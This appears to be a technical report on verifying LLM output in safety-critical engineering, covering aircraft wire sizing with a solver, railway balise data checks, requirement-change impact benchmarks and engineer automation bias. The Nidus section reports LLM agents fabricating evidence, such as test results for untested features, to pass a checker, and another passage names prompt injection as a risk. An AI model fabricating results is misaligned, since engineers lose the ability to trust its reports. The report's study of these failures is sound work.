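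Model compilers and simulators test larger pieces of a design. A compiler translates a design model into a form that other software can run, and it stops if it finds an error, such as a connector that refers to a component that doesn't exist. The DENSO workflow in the next section uses compilation this way. A simulator runs the design under chosen conditions, such as the fan starting while the supply voltage is low, and provides no evidence about other conditions.

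### The fan's wire as a solver receives it

The voltage drop is the current multiplied by the wire's length and its resistance per metre. The calculation uses assumed resistances of 0.033 ohm per metre for 20 AWG and 0.021 for 18 AWG, which are close to the figures in Avionics News (2020), 10.25 and 6.44 ohms per 1,000 feet. It ignores the small resistance of the return path through the aircraft's structure.

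- 20 AWG: 8 × 4 × 0.033 = 1.056 V, which exceeds the permitted 1.0 V.
- 18 AWG: 8 × 4 × 0.021 = 0.672 V, which is acceptable.

The current limit prevents overheating and must be checked separately from voltage drop, because a short wire can overheat while losing very little voltage. SAE's *AIR6540C Fundamentals in Wire Selection and Sizing for Aerospace Applications* requires a wire to meet both limits. The current limit depends on the wire's surroundings. In an example from Avionics News, 20 AWG suits a 10 A device on the ground at 68 °F with no other loaded wires in the bundle, but altitude, heat and other loaded wires further reduce the current it can carry.

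The example needs one more rule, about the breaker. Its rating must be at least the fan's current, or it will cut off a healthy fan, and at most the wire's limit, or it won't protect the wire. (Real rules for choosing breakers are more detailed.) In SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers, the whole problem looks like this:

```
(declare-const gauge Int)
(declare-const breaker Real)
(define-fun resistance () Real (ite (= gauge 20) 0.033 0.021))
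(define-fun limit () Real (ite (= gauge 20) 7.0 10.0))

(assert (or (= gauge 18) (= gauge 20)))
(assert (<= (* 8.0 4.0 resistance) 1.0))   ; voltage drop
(assert (<= 8.0 limit))                    ; wire current
(assert (<= 8.0 breaker))                  ; breaker carries the fan
(assert (<= breaker limit))                ; breaker protects the wire

(assert (= gauge 20))                      ; the LLM's recommendation
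(check-sat)
```

The operator comes first in this language, so `(<= 8.0 limit)` means that 8 A is no more than the limit. `ite` means "if, then, else" and selects the value for the gauge. The solver returns "unsat", which means that no breaker can make the 20 AWG recommendation satisfy all the constraints, and testing them one by one shows why.

| Constraint | 20 AWG | 18 AWG |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage drop at most 1.0 V | Fail: 1.056 V | Pass: 0.672 V |
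| Fan's current within revision D's limit | Fail: 8 A against 7 A | Pass: 8 A against 10 A |
| Breaker between the fan's current and the wire's limit | Fail: no rating fits | Pass for 8 to 10 A; the existing 5 A breaker fails |

The wire fails both revision D's limit and the voltage-drop check. If somebody had loaded revision C's 9 A limit by mistake, the wire would fail only the voltage-drop check, which depends on the length of the run. On a 3 m run, the drop would be 0.792 V and the wrong wire would pass both checks.

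The constraints are satisfiable without the line that contains the recommendation. The solver then returns 18 AWG and a breaker rating, which may well be exactly 8 A. Few engineers would fit a breaker with that rating, because it leaves no margin. The solver can still return it because none of the encoded rules requires a margin.

### Train control data and the B language

On lines with the European Train Control System (ETCS), track beacons called balises send trains data such as speed limits, gradients and distances. Errors in this data can be as dangerous as errors in software. Lecomte and Germain describe a French high-speed train that in 2019 passed through a turnout at 165 km/h where the limit was 100 km/h. Investigators later recommended that evaluations of ETCS data validation explicitly use testing and formal proof.

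Lecomte and Germain work at CLEARSY, a French company that checks such data using B's formal mathematical notation, which is built on sets, logic and arithmetic. One rule requires balises in the same group and on the same stretch of track to be at least 5 m apart. The company's solver tests every pair of these balises and reports any that break the rule.

Their catalogue contains 147 rules from four parts of the ETCS specification. Only 43 concern track geometry and can be tested from a model of the track. The other 104 concern the content and encoding of balise messages, the behaviour of equipment on the train, and operating procedures. So far the team has formalised 22 of the 43 geometry rules.

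The LLM, Claude, helped compile the catalogue and build the software that converts simulator data for the solver. It also wrote 82 rules, the 22 from the catalogue and 60 about good engineering practice and the data's internal consistency. It could read the database and propose edits through a logged interface, but it was not allowed to approve rules or scenarios.

The solver checks whether the data satisfies each rule. On a test track with planted errors, the team ran 42 of the rules. The solver returned "OK" for 28, "KO" (a violation) for seven and "NONE" for another seven, which had no relevant data to check. Each violation matched a planted error. Reporting NONE separately is good practice, because a rule about track loops tests nothing on a track without loops. But Lecomte and Germain don't report how many errors they planted, so the detection rate is unknown. The 28 OK results also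 don't show that those rules can detect errors, since a rule that accepted any data would return OK too.

The one documented case of a stopped error is weaker than the paper suggests. Claude wrote a simulation scenario in a valid format, but the simulator rejected it because it lacked two MD5 fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. This was a file check that would have rejected any file without the codes, not an ETCS rule, although the paper's abstract calls the scenario "semantically illegal". Claude's other mistakes are closer to real engineering errors. For example, it confused positions measured along one track segment with positions measured along the whole line, and it wrote distance rules that were too broad. The toolchain or a reviewer caught these mistakes, but the paper gives no count of them.

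Lecomte and Germain list four remaining risks:

- No rule covers the error.
- A rule is wrong and lets the error through.
- The LLM's capability changes over time.
- An engineer's input contains text that the LLM treats as an instruction (prompt injection).

The conversion software adds a fifth. The solver is certified as a verification tool for railway software up to the highest integrity level, but the programs that prepare its data are not. The study reports work in progress. The team had run only three rules on a realistic database, for a track with six balises, and all three passed. The team had not yet published the results of its human reviews.

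### What two other systems check

*Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) applies the same arrangement to a project's engineering record. Its software keeps requirements, design elements, test evidence and the links between them in one file. When an LLM agent proposes a change, the software checks it against a set of conditions (238 in the main project) and saves it only if they all hold. For instance, if an agent adds a requirement without linking it to a component, the software rejects the change and identifies the missing link. These checks don't need a solver because every value in the file is already known. Nidus uses the Z3 solver only when somebody writes or combines conditions, to confirm that they don't contradict one another.

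Gorinevski tested the conditions by trying to remove 49 elements from a trial record. Nidus rejected 32 of the removals. It protected all 11 links and all six components, but none of the five connectors between components and none of the ten conditions. Gorinevski then added a condition for connectors. He explains that the main project marks its conditions as permanent, while the trial did not. The test was useful because it revealed the connector gap, but it was one developer's test of his own system, for which he has filed a patent application.

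Agents also found ways to pass without doing the work. Gorinevski counts 78 incidents of fabricated evidence, including test results for features that no agent had tested. Nidus now runs the tests itself and records the result, so an agent can't just declare success. Any company that lets an LLM retry until a checker accepts its proposal should expect similar behavior and keep a log of the failed attempts.

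*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Hallucination-Free Requirements Reuse* (Ibrahim, 2026) describes a system that selects requirements for a new product from a tree of existing ones. An LLM reads a description of the product and proposes a selection. A small program then checks that the selection includes the mandatory requirements, makes exactly one choice where the tree allows only one and at least one where it allows several, and contains no requirement without its parent. In one trial, the description asked for something "cheap and lightweight", and the LLM left out mandatory security requirements, but the program rejected the omission.

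All ten trials ended with a selection that was valid in structure. Ibrahim also compared three of them with selections made by hand.

| Product | Share of selected requirements in the manual selection | Share of the manual selection found |
|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping, small business | 31% | 100% |
| Record-keeping, government agency | 58% | 58% |
| Smart home for an elderly person | 81% | 75% |

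For the small business that wanted something cheap, more than two thirds of the requirements the system selected were absent from the manual selection. For the government agency, the system missed 42% of the expected requirements, although the paper's abstract claims "100% requirement coverage". Ibrahim replies that many different selections are legitimate, which is true where the tree leaves a choice, but the program never checks whether a selection suits the customer. The selections can accurately be called "valid in structure" but not "hallucination-free", because the LLM can still present a requirement as needed when nothing in the description supports it.

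Nidus has a similar gap. It checks that each requirement is linked to a component, but a link to the wrong component can pass this check. Gorinevski is more careful about this than Ibrahim, since he states that Nidus guarantees only the conditions somebody has encoded. As described, neither system would have detected the problem with the fan's wire, but Nidus is easier to extend because a company could add a condition on voltage drop.

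### Rule coverage

A checker's "pass" is only as informative as its rule coverage, which is the share of applicable rules that it tests. In the train control study, the 22 formalised rules make up 51% of the 43 that the track model can support, but only 15% of the whole catalogue. The larger total of 82 rules does not measure coverage of the specification, because 60 of them are not in the catalogue.

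Coverage should also reflect which rules people break. Suppose 40 rules apply to a change of wire and a company has encoded 30, so its coverage is 75%. It then reviews 50 past wiring errors and finds that 20 involved one of the ten missing rules, mostly those on bend radius and distance from hot pipes. The encoded rules therefore address only 60% of the errors, and the company now knows which rules to encode next.

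Some of the missing rules are hard to state formally. *interwhen* (2026) gives "respond as soon as possible" as an example of a soft rule. Engineering specifications contain many soft rules, such as a requirement that a connector be "readily accessible". A company can sometimes replace one with a measurable rule, such as that a mechanic must be able to reach the connector after removing a single panel. Otherwise, the rule belongs on the engineer's checklist, and the checker's report should list it as untested.

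An LLM may help find problems that no rule covers. *Can AI Really Review a Schematic?* (2026), an article E-Sharp AB contributed to Electronic Design, claims that generative AI can find design errors that rule checkers miss. The claim is plausible, though it comes from a vendor. A problem reported by an LLM is a reason for an engineer to look, but a design should not pass just because the LLM reports no problems.

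### Errors in translating text into rules

Encoding rules by hand is slow, so companies want LLMs to do it. That moves the risk of error from the recommendation to the checker. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out that a rule engine guarantees only that it executes the encoded rules correctly. But people will tend to trust its result more than an LLM's, even when the rule behind it is wrong.

In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to translate 112 aerospace requirements into temporal logic, a notation with exact symbols for "always", "eventually" and "until". The model identified 98.5% of the facts but combined them correctly in only 49 formulas. One requirement told a navigation system to average two sensors unless either of two events occurred. The correct formula applies the average until one of the events happens. GPT-4o's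 formula applies it whenever neither event is present, so averaging would resume once an event ended. The formula was valid in form, so software would have accepted it.

Accuracy rose to 88.4% when the LLM only filled in a structured outline and an ordinary program built the formula. Much the same team later added a dictionary of technical terms and tested this approach on 79 requirements for a satellite's control software. *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports 67 correct formulas with GPT-4o, compared with 27 when the model translated directly. Nine were still wrong, and the system also produced formulas for three requirements when it should have abstained, because the experts considered them impossible to formalise. These models are old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but nobody could have identified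 the nine wrong formulas without the experts' own translations.

People make such errors too. The satellite paper explains how to encode a condition that must last for 44.8 seconds. In the text, the counter must exceed 44.8, but in a figure it must be 44.8 or less. A checker built from the figure would accept exactly the cases it should reject.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) sorts translation errors into types that a reviewer can look for, such as "and" in place of "if", a missing "not", "some" in place of "all", and a condition swapped with its consequence. It also lists omitted statements and invented ones.

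A correct rule can still give a wrong result if its input data is wrong. If someone enters the fan's wire as 3.7 m long, 20 AWG passes the voltage-drop rule at 0.977 V. The result also depends on what "length" means. If the current returned through a second wire instead of the aircraft's structure, the path would be 8 m long and even 18 AWG would lose 1.344 V. Early drafts of the train control rules failed for a similar reason, as the solver multiplies distances by 100 and the drafts did not.

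### Reviewing and testing the rules

CLEARSY already required an engineer other than the author to review each rule, and it now applies this to rules that Claude drafts. The reviewer compares the rule with the clause and rejects the rule if it covers more or less than the clause. The company also reviews the converted data and every reported violation, since the fault may be in the rule rather than the track.

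Back-translation can help the reviewer decide which encoded rules to check. Habib and colleagues turn each rule back into an English sentence and ask an LLM whether the original text states it. On 714 access-policy sentences, this check flagged 10.5% for human review and found 26 of the 31 that contained errors. It missed the other five, so it reduces the reviewer's work but can't replace her. Access policies are also simpler than most engineering rules.

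A company can check whether its tests would detect a wrong rule by changing a rule on purpose and rerunning the test designs. At least one verdict should change. Habib and colleagues recount an earlier experiment of this kind, in which tests of a policy's structure caught only 9.2% of the planted errors. The tests confirmed that every rule was well formed, but a well-formed rule can still be wrong, for example if it gives access to a patient's whole record where the text allows only an identification number.

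For the fan's wire, four faults and four test designs might look like this. All the designs carry 8 A.

| Deliberate fault in the rules | Test design | Correct verdict | Verdict with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 9 A from revision C | 20 AWG, 3 m, 9 A breaker | Fail | Pass |
| Return wire ignored | 18 AWG, 4 m each way, 10 A breaker | Fail | Pass |
| Voltage comparison reversed | 18 AWG, 4 m, 10 A breaker | Pass | Fail |
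| Breaker rule missing | 18 AWG, 4 m, 5 A breaker | Fail | Pass |

The first test uses a 3 m wire because, with the original 4 m, the voltage-drop rule would reject the design anyway and the outdated limit would go unnoticed. Each rule therefore needs a test design that breaks only that rule.

*Confidently Wrong* recommends that subject experts write the test cases, including unusual ones, and that no rule be used until it passes them. The expert should work from the specification without seeing the encoded rule. If the LLM that drafted the rule also writes its tests, the same misreading of an "unless" can end up in both, and the faulty rule will pass.

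## Checking the scope and impact of a proposed change

Suppose the engineer chooses 18 AWG wire for the new fan, and a designer enters it in the next release of the aircraft's wiring design. Software compares this release with the previous one and finds three differences: a new fan, a thicker wire to the fan and a new version of a radio. The change request reads "Replace the obsolete cooling fan and resize its wire". Another team revised the radio in the same week for unrelated reasons.

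Whoever assesses the change has to determine which of the observed differences the request authorises, and then what else those differences affect. A mistake in the first step carries over into the second. If the radio is wrongly included in the fan's change, the impact report will list the radio's connectors and manual, which are correctly traced but irrelevant. If the wire is wrongly left out, nobody will look for the parts that depend on it. Solver checks can't determine which differences are authorised, because the radio may meet every encoded rule and still be outside the request.

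### Counting misses and false alarms

The answer to each question is a set of items, so researchers score both the same way. Suppose a change affects ten items, and a tool lists twelve, of which eight are right. The tool has missed two items and included four that the change does not affect.

- Precision is the share of the listed items that are right: 8 of 12, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of the affected items that the tool lists: 8 of 10, or 80%.
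- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives about 0.73 here. It reaches 1 only if the list is perfect.

F1 gives a missed item and a superfluous item the same weight, although their consequences differ. A reviewer can usually strike out a superfluous item in a few minutes. A missed item causes no trouble until somebody discovers it, perhaps a mechanic whose new wire doesn't fit the connector or a pilot whose breaker trips.

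If two more tools were tested on the same ten affected items, one might list six items, all correct, and the other seventeen, including all ten. Their F1 scores would be 0.75 and 0.74, although the first tool misses four affected items and the second misses none. For this reason, *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis*, the paper on ProReFiCIA, compares its prompts by F2, a variant that gives recall more weight. The two tools' F2 scores would be 0.65 and 0.88.

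The case for favouring recall is weaker for the first question, where precision also matters. An extra entry in the list of authorised differences can let a change into the product baseline that nobody reviewed under the right request.

### Selecting the authorised differences

LOGIC, the aircraft wiring benchmark from October 2026, uses 168 synthetic scenarios to test the first question separately from the second. In each scenario, an LLM selects from the software's list of differences or abstains. A program then traces the selected differences through a graph that links components, pins, wires, requirements and tests, going up to three links from the starting point. The LLM never receives the graph.

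In 144 scenarios, at least one difference is the right answer. Of these, 96 have fairly literal requests, which contain an identifier, name or value that leads to the right difference. The other 48 are mostly harder, and some describe an item only by its function or connections. In the remaining 24 scenarios, the system should abstain.

Shoaib and colleagues tested three LLMs and two simple programs. The evidence-matching program selects a difference if the request contains a complete name, identifier or value that appears in that difference's record and no other. The word-overlap program selects whichever differences share the most words with the request, provided they share at least two. The table gives F1 scores.

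| Method | Literal requests (96) | Literal, 4 differences listed | Literal, 64 differences listed | Items described by their connections (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence matching | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Word overlap | 0.9677 | 1.0000 | 0.9091 | 0.1772 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.7791 | 1.0000 | 0.5063 | 0.5000 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.7698 | 0.9750 | 0.6190 | 0.6400 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6639 | 0.8861 | 0.4384 | 0.5000 |

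Selecting every difference in the release, as a careless impact report does, gives perfect recall but an F1 of only 0.09 on the literal requests.

A program can look up the identifier in a request to "replace wire W-204", but a request to thicken "the wire between the breaker panel and the cooling unit" may contain no identifier, so the reader has to work out which wire connects the two. Evidence matching found nothing useful in the 12 requests of this kind, while the LLMs did moderately well. With so few cases, the size of their advantage is uncertain, and the methods did not differ significantly in how many selections they got exactly right.

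However, evidence matching scored 0.7619 on paraphrases that described an item's function, higher than any of the LLMs, presumably because many of those requests still contained a distinctive name or value.

The perfect score for literal requests comes partly from the benchmark's design. The researchers wrote those requests to contain recoverable evidence, which is what the program looks for. Real requests contain old part names, private abbreviations and typing errors. No independent engineers have checked how realistic the scenarios are.

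The decline with longer lists is more worrying, because an ordinary release can contain dozens of differences. On the 48 harder requests, the LLMs scored at least 0.90 when the list had four differences and between 0.14 and 0.40 when it had 64. Graph size mattered much less. When the graph grew from about 1,000 to 100,000 nodes, Llama's F1 for affected items on these requests fell only from 0.724 to 0.699.

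That stability does not measure the quality of a company's own graph. In LOGIC, the answer key and the impact report come from the same graph and tracing rules, so a correct selection always produces a perfect report. If a company's graph lacks the link between a wire and its breaker, the report will omit the breaker even when the LLM selects correctly.

One way to combine the methods is to keep only the LLM selections that have literal support in the request. This raised the three LLMs' scores on literal requests to between 0.80 and 0.89. On the harder requests, though, 31 of the 130 selections it removed were correct. A missing match doesn't contradict a selection, so an unsupported selection should go to an engineer with a note that the program found no literal evidence for it. Shoaib and colleagues suggest labelling selections as supported, contradicted or unresolved, but they haven't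 yet tested a program that detects contradictions.

### When the system should abstain

The 24 requests that should get an abstention fall into four groups of six. Ambiguous requests fit several differences. Conflicting requests contain incompatible evidence, such as the fan's name with the radio's part number. Underspecified requests lack a detail that would identify the difference, and unmatched requests concern something that didn't change in this release.

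On their own, the LLMs were bad at abstaining. Qwen abstained correctly in ten cases, and Llama and Mistral never did. The software rejected four outputs from each model as unusable. In all other cases, the LLM selected a difference, which led to an unsafe report.

Shoaib and colleagues then tried a simple policy in which the system abstains if none of the differences the LLM selected has literal support in the request.

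| Model | Unsafe reports out of 24, before | After | Answerable requests that got a report, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 4 | 83.3% | 67.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 20 | 4 | 99.3% | 74.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 | 4 | 86.8% | 59.7% |

Correct abstentions rose to 16 of 24 for every model, but coverage, the share of answerable requests that get a report, fell by 16 to 27 percentage points. Engineers would have to manually handle the requests that no longer get a report, which is acceptable if the requests are few and the staff expect it.

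All the remaining unsafe reports concerned conflicting requests. Each model still produced unsafe reports for four of the six, because the policy only checks whether literal evidence exists, and conflicting requests contain plenty of it. Evidence matching without an LLM produced unsafe reports for all six, but it correctly abstained on the other 18 requests that called for abstention and still reported on 87.5% of the answerable requests. On this test, adding an LLM prevented two unsafe reports but reduced coverage considerably.

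A company needs a separate check for conflicts. A program can extract every identifier in a request and ask the engineer to confirm the list whenever the identifiers belong to different items. Asking is better than refusing the request because some requests will legitimately cover several changes.

If a system abstains from assessing a change and the screen shows an empty impact list, a busy reader will think the change affects nothing. The screen should show that no assessment took place, and the trace record should include the reason.

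Shoaib and colleagues designed the policy after examining the main results, so it needs testing on new cases. They also tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small enough for a company to run on its own computers. Today's largest models may well handle long lists and vague requests better, but a company that plans to use one should test it on these, and on the conflicting requests, before dropping the simple program.

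### Finding the differences between two documents

Conventional software can compare two wiring designs because their data is structured. But a customer or standards body usually sends a revised PDF with renumbered sections and reworded paragraphs, so someone has to find out what changed. *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering* (Cheng, Liao et al., 2026) describes a system from the University of Oldenburg and the car-parts supplier DENSO for finding these changes.

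Their first version asked an LLM to summarise a section, find its predecessor and list the changes, all in one go. It skipped instructions and invented content, and larger models reduced these problems without removing them. The team then divided the work:

1. Software splits both documents into sections and stores them.
2. For each new section, several LLMs name the related old sections, and software merges their answers.
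3. A similarity check flags doubtful matches.
4. An LLM compares the new text with the matched old text and quotes its evidence for each change.
5. Software checks the quotations.

In the comparison step, the system can prompt the LLM to look for one kind of change at a time, such as a different number or a "shall" that has become a "may". The LLM receives a few pages instead of two whole documents.

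DENSO's customer documents are confidential, so the team tested section matching on versions 3.1 and 4.0 of Automotive SPICE, a public standard for assessing development processes. Each version has about 150 pages. Going section by section worked far better than the single prompt. Merging the answers of three open models, with roughly 20 to 32 billion parameters each, raised recall to 0.79. The merged list contains every section any model named. A majority vote would have given a shorter list and probably more misses.

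The merged list also contains wrong matches, and the similarity check removes many of them. Call the new section N, its proposed match M, and some randomly chosen old sections R₁ to R_K. If M really is related to N, it should resemble N more than the random sections do:

s(N, M) > s(N, Rₖ) for each k from 1 to K

Here, s is TF-IDF cosine similarity, a conventional measure of text similarity that compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. The score is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. The software raises a warning about a match M if at least 30% of randomly drawn sections score as high as M or higher. For example, if M scores 0.35 and three of ten random sections score 0.35 or more, the match gets a warning.

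Discarding the matches with warnings raised precision to 0.87 and slightly lowered recall. However, the software may discard a correct match if an author has rewritten a section in different vocabulary, leaving few shared words. A safety-critical project should show flagged matches to a person instead of deleting them, because a lost match can hide a changed requirement.

Each reported change includes a description and exact quotations from the old and new sections. If the LLM classifies a rule as new, it states that the old version has no counterpart. Software then compares the quoted new text with the old section and raises a warning if they are too similar. For example, if the LLM reports revision D's 7 A limit as a new rule but revision C contains nearly the same sentence with 9 A, the warning would lead the reviewer to the changed limit. An entailment test also raises a warning if the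 description contradicts the quotations. Cheng and colleagues give scores for matching sections but not for the final list of changes, which a buyer would most want.

### Finding the affected requirements

Once a company knows what has changed, it can ask what else the change affects. ProReFiCIA and DRILS answer this for written requirements.

ProReFiCIA gives GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the proposed change and the complete list of requirements. The LLM identifies the requirements the change affects, then rechecks those it left out. Finally, a filter ranks the candidates and removes unlikely ones. The main test used 192 requirements for a satellite data link and 11 changes, with 33 affected requirements to find.

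| Set-up | Found | Missed | Superfluous |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 23 | 10 | 9 |
| With the second look | 28 | 5 | 49 |
| With the second look and the filter | 28 | 5 | 30 |
| The same, with background knowledge | 30 | 3 | 35 |
| One requirement at a time, no filter | 33 | 0 | 252 |

With the filter, average recall per change was 85.7%, and an engineer had to read 3.0% of the requirements, or five or six per change. Adding background knowledge from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles on satellite topics raised these figures to 95.8% and 3.4%. For example, one change mentioned only an "EMC guideline" (electromagnetic compatibility), and the LLM missed requirements about the equipment's surroundings, such as temperature and humidity, until it was given a short description of the term. A company's own glossary would probably help even more.

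Asking about each requirement separately found every affected requirement, but left about 26 requirements to read per change. The paper reports this as 35.9% of the requirements, but its own counts give 13.5%. When a change could endanger an aircraft, reading 26 short requirements is well worth it to avoid five misses, though 11 changes are too few to establish that recall would be perfect elsewhere.

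DRILS, which comes partly from the same researchers, adds a map of how the requirements depend on one another, such as when one implements or conflicts with another. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 each list requirements that the change may affect, with reasons, and a Gemini model selects which to keep. Etezadi and colleagues, including Ramesh and Peranandam of General Motors, tested DRILS on three automotive systems: parking assistance with 67 requirements, traffic-jam assistance with 31 and adaptive headlights with 40. They also ran ProReFiCIA on the same data. The satellite figures for precision and F1 below are calculated from the counts above.

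| System | Test data | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReFiCIA | Satellite, 11 changes | 85.7% | 48% | 0.62 |
| ProReFiCIA with background knowledge | Satellite, 11 changes | 95.8% | 46% | 0.61 |
| ProReFiCIA | Three automotive sets, 31 changes | 84.3% | 41.3% | 0.55 |
| DRILS without the dependency map | Three automotive sets, 31 changes | 81.2% | 73.8% | 0.77 |
| DRILS | Three automotive sets, 31 changes | 87.1% | 76.3% | 0.81 |

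DRILS mainly reduces the number of unaffected requirements that engineers have to read. Its precision is statistically significantly higher than ProReFiCIA's on all three sets, while recall does not differ significantly on any. For traffic-jam assistance, ProReFiCIA found slightly more of the affected requirements.

The final filtering step in both systems should be treated with some caution. Before the Gemini model filtered the proposals, the two proposing LLMs together found 91.0% of the affected requirements, though only about a fifth of their proposals were right. Without this filter, an engineer would have had to read about 12 requirements per change for parking assistance, instead of three or four. In ProReFiCIA's test with background knowledge, the filter spared the engineer from reading about two requirements per change but deleted one that was affected. When the lists are this short,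 a safety-critical project can skip the filter and have an engineer read every proposed requirement.

These automotive requirements come from a university course with industrial partners, and two of the DRILS researchers wrote the changes and the answer key. Industrial specifications are often far longer than these. DRILS also used a dependency map that people had made and checked by hand. A company without such a map could recover the links with an LLM, but its map would contain the kinds of error described earlier for trace links.

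### Editing a system model

Some companies keep their design as a model in SysML v2, a language that describes a system's parts, connections and requirements in text that software can process. An LLM can then propose the design change itself, and software can check the edited model.

In an example from Cheng and colleagues, an LLM updates the model of a simplified emergency braking system, making one small edit for each changed requirement. Software compiles the model after every edit and runs extra checks, such as whether two outputs feed the same input. If an edit fails, the engineer knows which requirement caused it.

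A model that had passed its checks could still break when gpt-oss:120b assembled the final file. The LLM repeatedly wrote a full stop where the language requires a double colon, and the file no longer compiled. The system therefore stores each version that passes and restores the latest one if the final file fails. The restored version may lack the most recent change, so the engineer has to receive the failure message along with the working file. Otherwise, the engineer may not notice that the change is missing.

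*Semantic-Aware Change Management for SysML v2 Using Large Language Models* (von Heißen, Hanke and colleagues, 2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IEM, describes a method that starts from a plain-language request. A search retrieves the relevant parts of the SysML v2 model and some of their neighbours. The LLM then proposes an ordered series of additions, updates and deletions. Software checks the syntax, separately checks the meaning for duplicates and departures from the request, and then saves a record of the differences.

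von Heißen and colleagues demonstrate the method on a model of a coffee machine. That shows that the steps work together, but it can't show how often the edits would be right in a model of an aircraft. The limited search keeps costs down and probably helps the LLM, given how badly the models in LOGIC handled long lists. It also means that an affected part that the search leaves out never reaches the LLM.

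Compilation catches errors of form in either system. A compiler will accept an 18 AWG wire that leads to the wrong fan.

### The fan's change, from request to impact list

The request for the fan authorises two of the three differences in the release, the new fan and the thicker wire. LOGIC's evidence-matching program might select neither, because it accepts only evidence that is unique to one difference, and the words "cooling fan" probably appear in the records of both. A request form with compulsory fields for part and wire numbers would solve this without an LLM.

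Starting from the fan and the wire, the engineer follows the links to four affected items.

| Affected item | Reason | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | The existing 5 A rating is below the fan's 8 A | Fit a suitable breaker rated no higher than the wire's 10 A limit |
| Connector contacts | Contacts made for 22 AWG may not accept 18 AWG | Check their wire size and current rating, and replace them if necessary |
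| Harness drawing | It shows the old wire, and perhaps the old contacts | Issue a new revision with the right effectivity |
| Electrical load analysis | The fan draws 5 A more than before | Recalculate the load on the 28 V supply |

ProReFiCIA and DRILS would not list the breaker or the contacts, because they search only requirements. A program that traces links would find both if the links exist and it follows enough of them. Suppose the graph leads from the wire to the breaker's terminal, then to the breaker, the power supply and the load analysis. With LOGIC's limit of three links, the trace would stop at the power supply and omit the load analysis.

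The fan's change excludes the revised radio and its connectors and manual, but the radio may still affect the fan's load analysis. Suppose the 28 V supply has 6 A to spare, the fan draws an extra 5 A, and the new radio draws 2 A more than the old one. Either change fits alone, but together they exceed the spare capacity by 1 A. The load analysis therefore has to cover the aircraft with both changes installed, even though each change keeps its own request and approval.

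## Review by engineers

Suppose the LLM now recommends 18 AWG wire and a 10 A breaker for the new fan. The recommendation passes the source lookup, the solver and the impact trace, then goes to an engineer, who can see that it passed all three checks but still has to judge four things.

The engineer has to check the intent behind the request, which the automated checks don't evaluate. If the old fan kept failing because it was too small for the equipment it cooled, a like-for-like replacement would meet the request without fixing the problem. She also has to check the assumptions. For instance, if the new fan sits on a composite panel, the current can't return through the aircraft's structure, and 18 AWG wire no longer passes the voltage check. Finally, she has to apply the constraints that nobody has encoded, such as whether the thicker wire can bend around a bracket without damage.

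The omissions come last. The fault-finding page of the maintenance manual may still give 3 A as the fan's normal current, so a mechanic who measures 8 A will replace a healthy fan. Nothing on the engineer's screen points to that page. Doctors who check AI-written notes have the same difficulty, according to *For the record*, a review of voice-based note-taking tools in healthcare.

### Automation bias

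Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite available evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an engineer accepts 20 AWG although she has revision D open in another window. In an error of omission, she misses a problem, such as the 5 A breaker, because the machine didn't flag it.

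*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributes over-reliance to how people allocate limited attention. Careful people over-rely too, so laziness is a poor explanation. An engineer who has read fifty correct recommendations has little reason to give the fifty-first much attention.

The effort needed to correct a recommendation also affects review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable attitude towards AI. Most review screens make rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it. Accepting the fan's wire takes one click, while rejecting it means writing a reason, finding the right gauge and delaying the change.

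An LLM's fluent writing probably makes its errors harder for engineers to catch. The errors usually come without the warning signs that often appear in a tired colleague's draft, such as a missing unit or a clumsy sentence where the author was unsure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this effect plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

### What safety engineers have studied

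There seems to be no published experiment on how often engineers catch wrong LLM recommendations about a physical design. Safety engineers have mostly analysed the risk without measuring it.

*Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (Zafar, Carella and Mata, 2025), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, applies a hazard analysis to engineers who work with LLMs. The method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats accidents as failures of control and covers people and procedures as well as broken components. For the fan, the engineer's approval would be a control action. Her approval is unsafe if the recommendation is wrong, or if she gives it before anyone has recalculated the electrical load. Zafar and colleagues found risks in the tool's behaviour and in the interaction between engineer and LLM. They propose validation practices and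 training, but acknowledge that these still need to be tested.

Fraunhofer IKS is also developing an assistant for hazard analysis in which the engineer leads the LLM through fixed steps. Its paper *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* argues that free-form prompting suits this work badly because the output is inconsistently structured and hard to review systematically. That is a sensible reason to impose a structure, though a structure can also make a weak analysis look complete.

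NASA's examination concerns assurance arguments, which are structured cases that a system is safe, built from claims and supporting evidence. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) surveys 14 works that proposed using LLMs to write such arguments, find "defeaters" (reasons an argument might fail) or translate arguments into formal notation. Eight included a study of how well this worked. Some of these studies asked the LLM questions about notation that online manuals answer. Others tested whether it could reproduce a human-written argument or list of defeaters. In one, the LLM fully matched more than half of the known defeaters for 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider.

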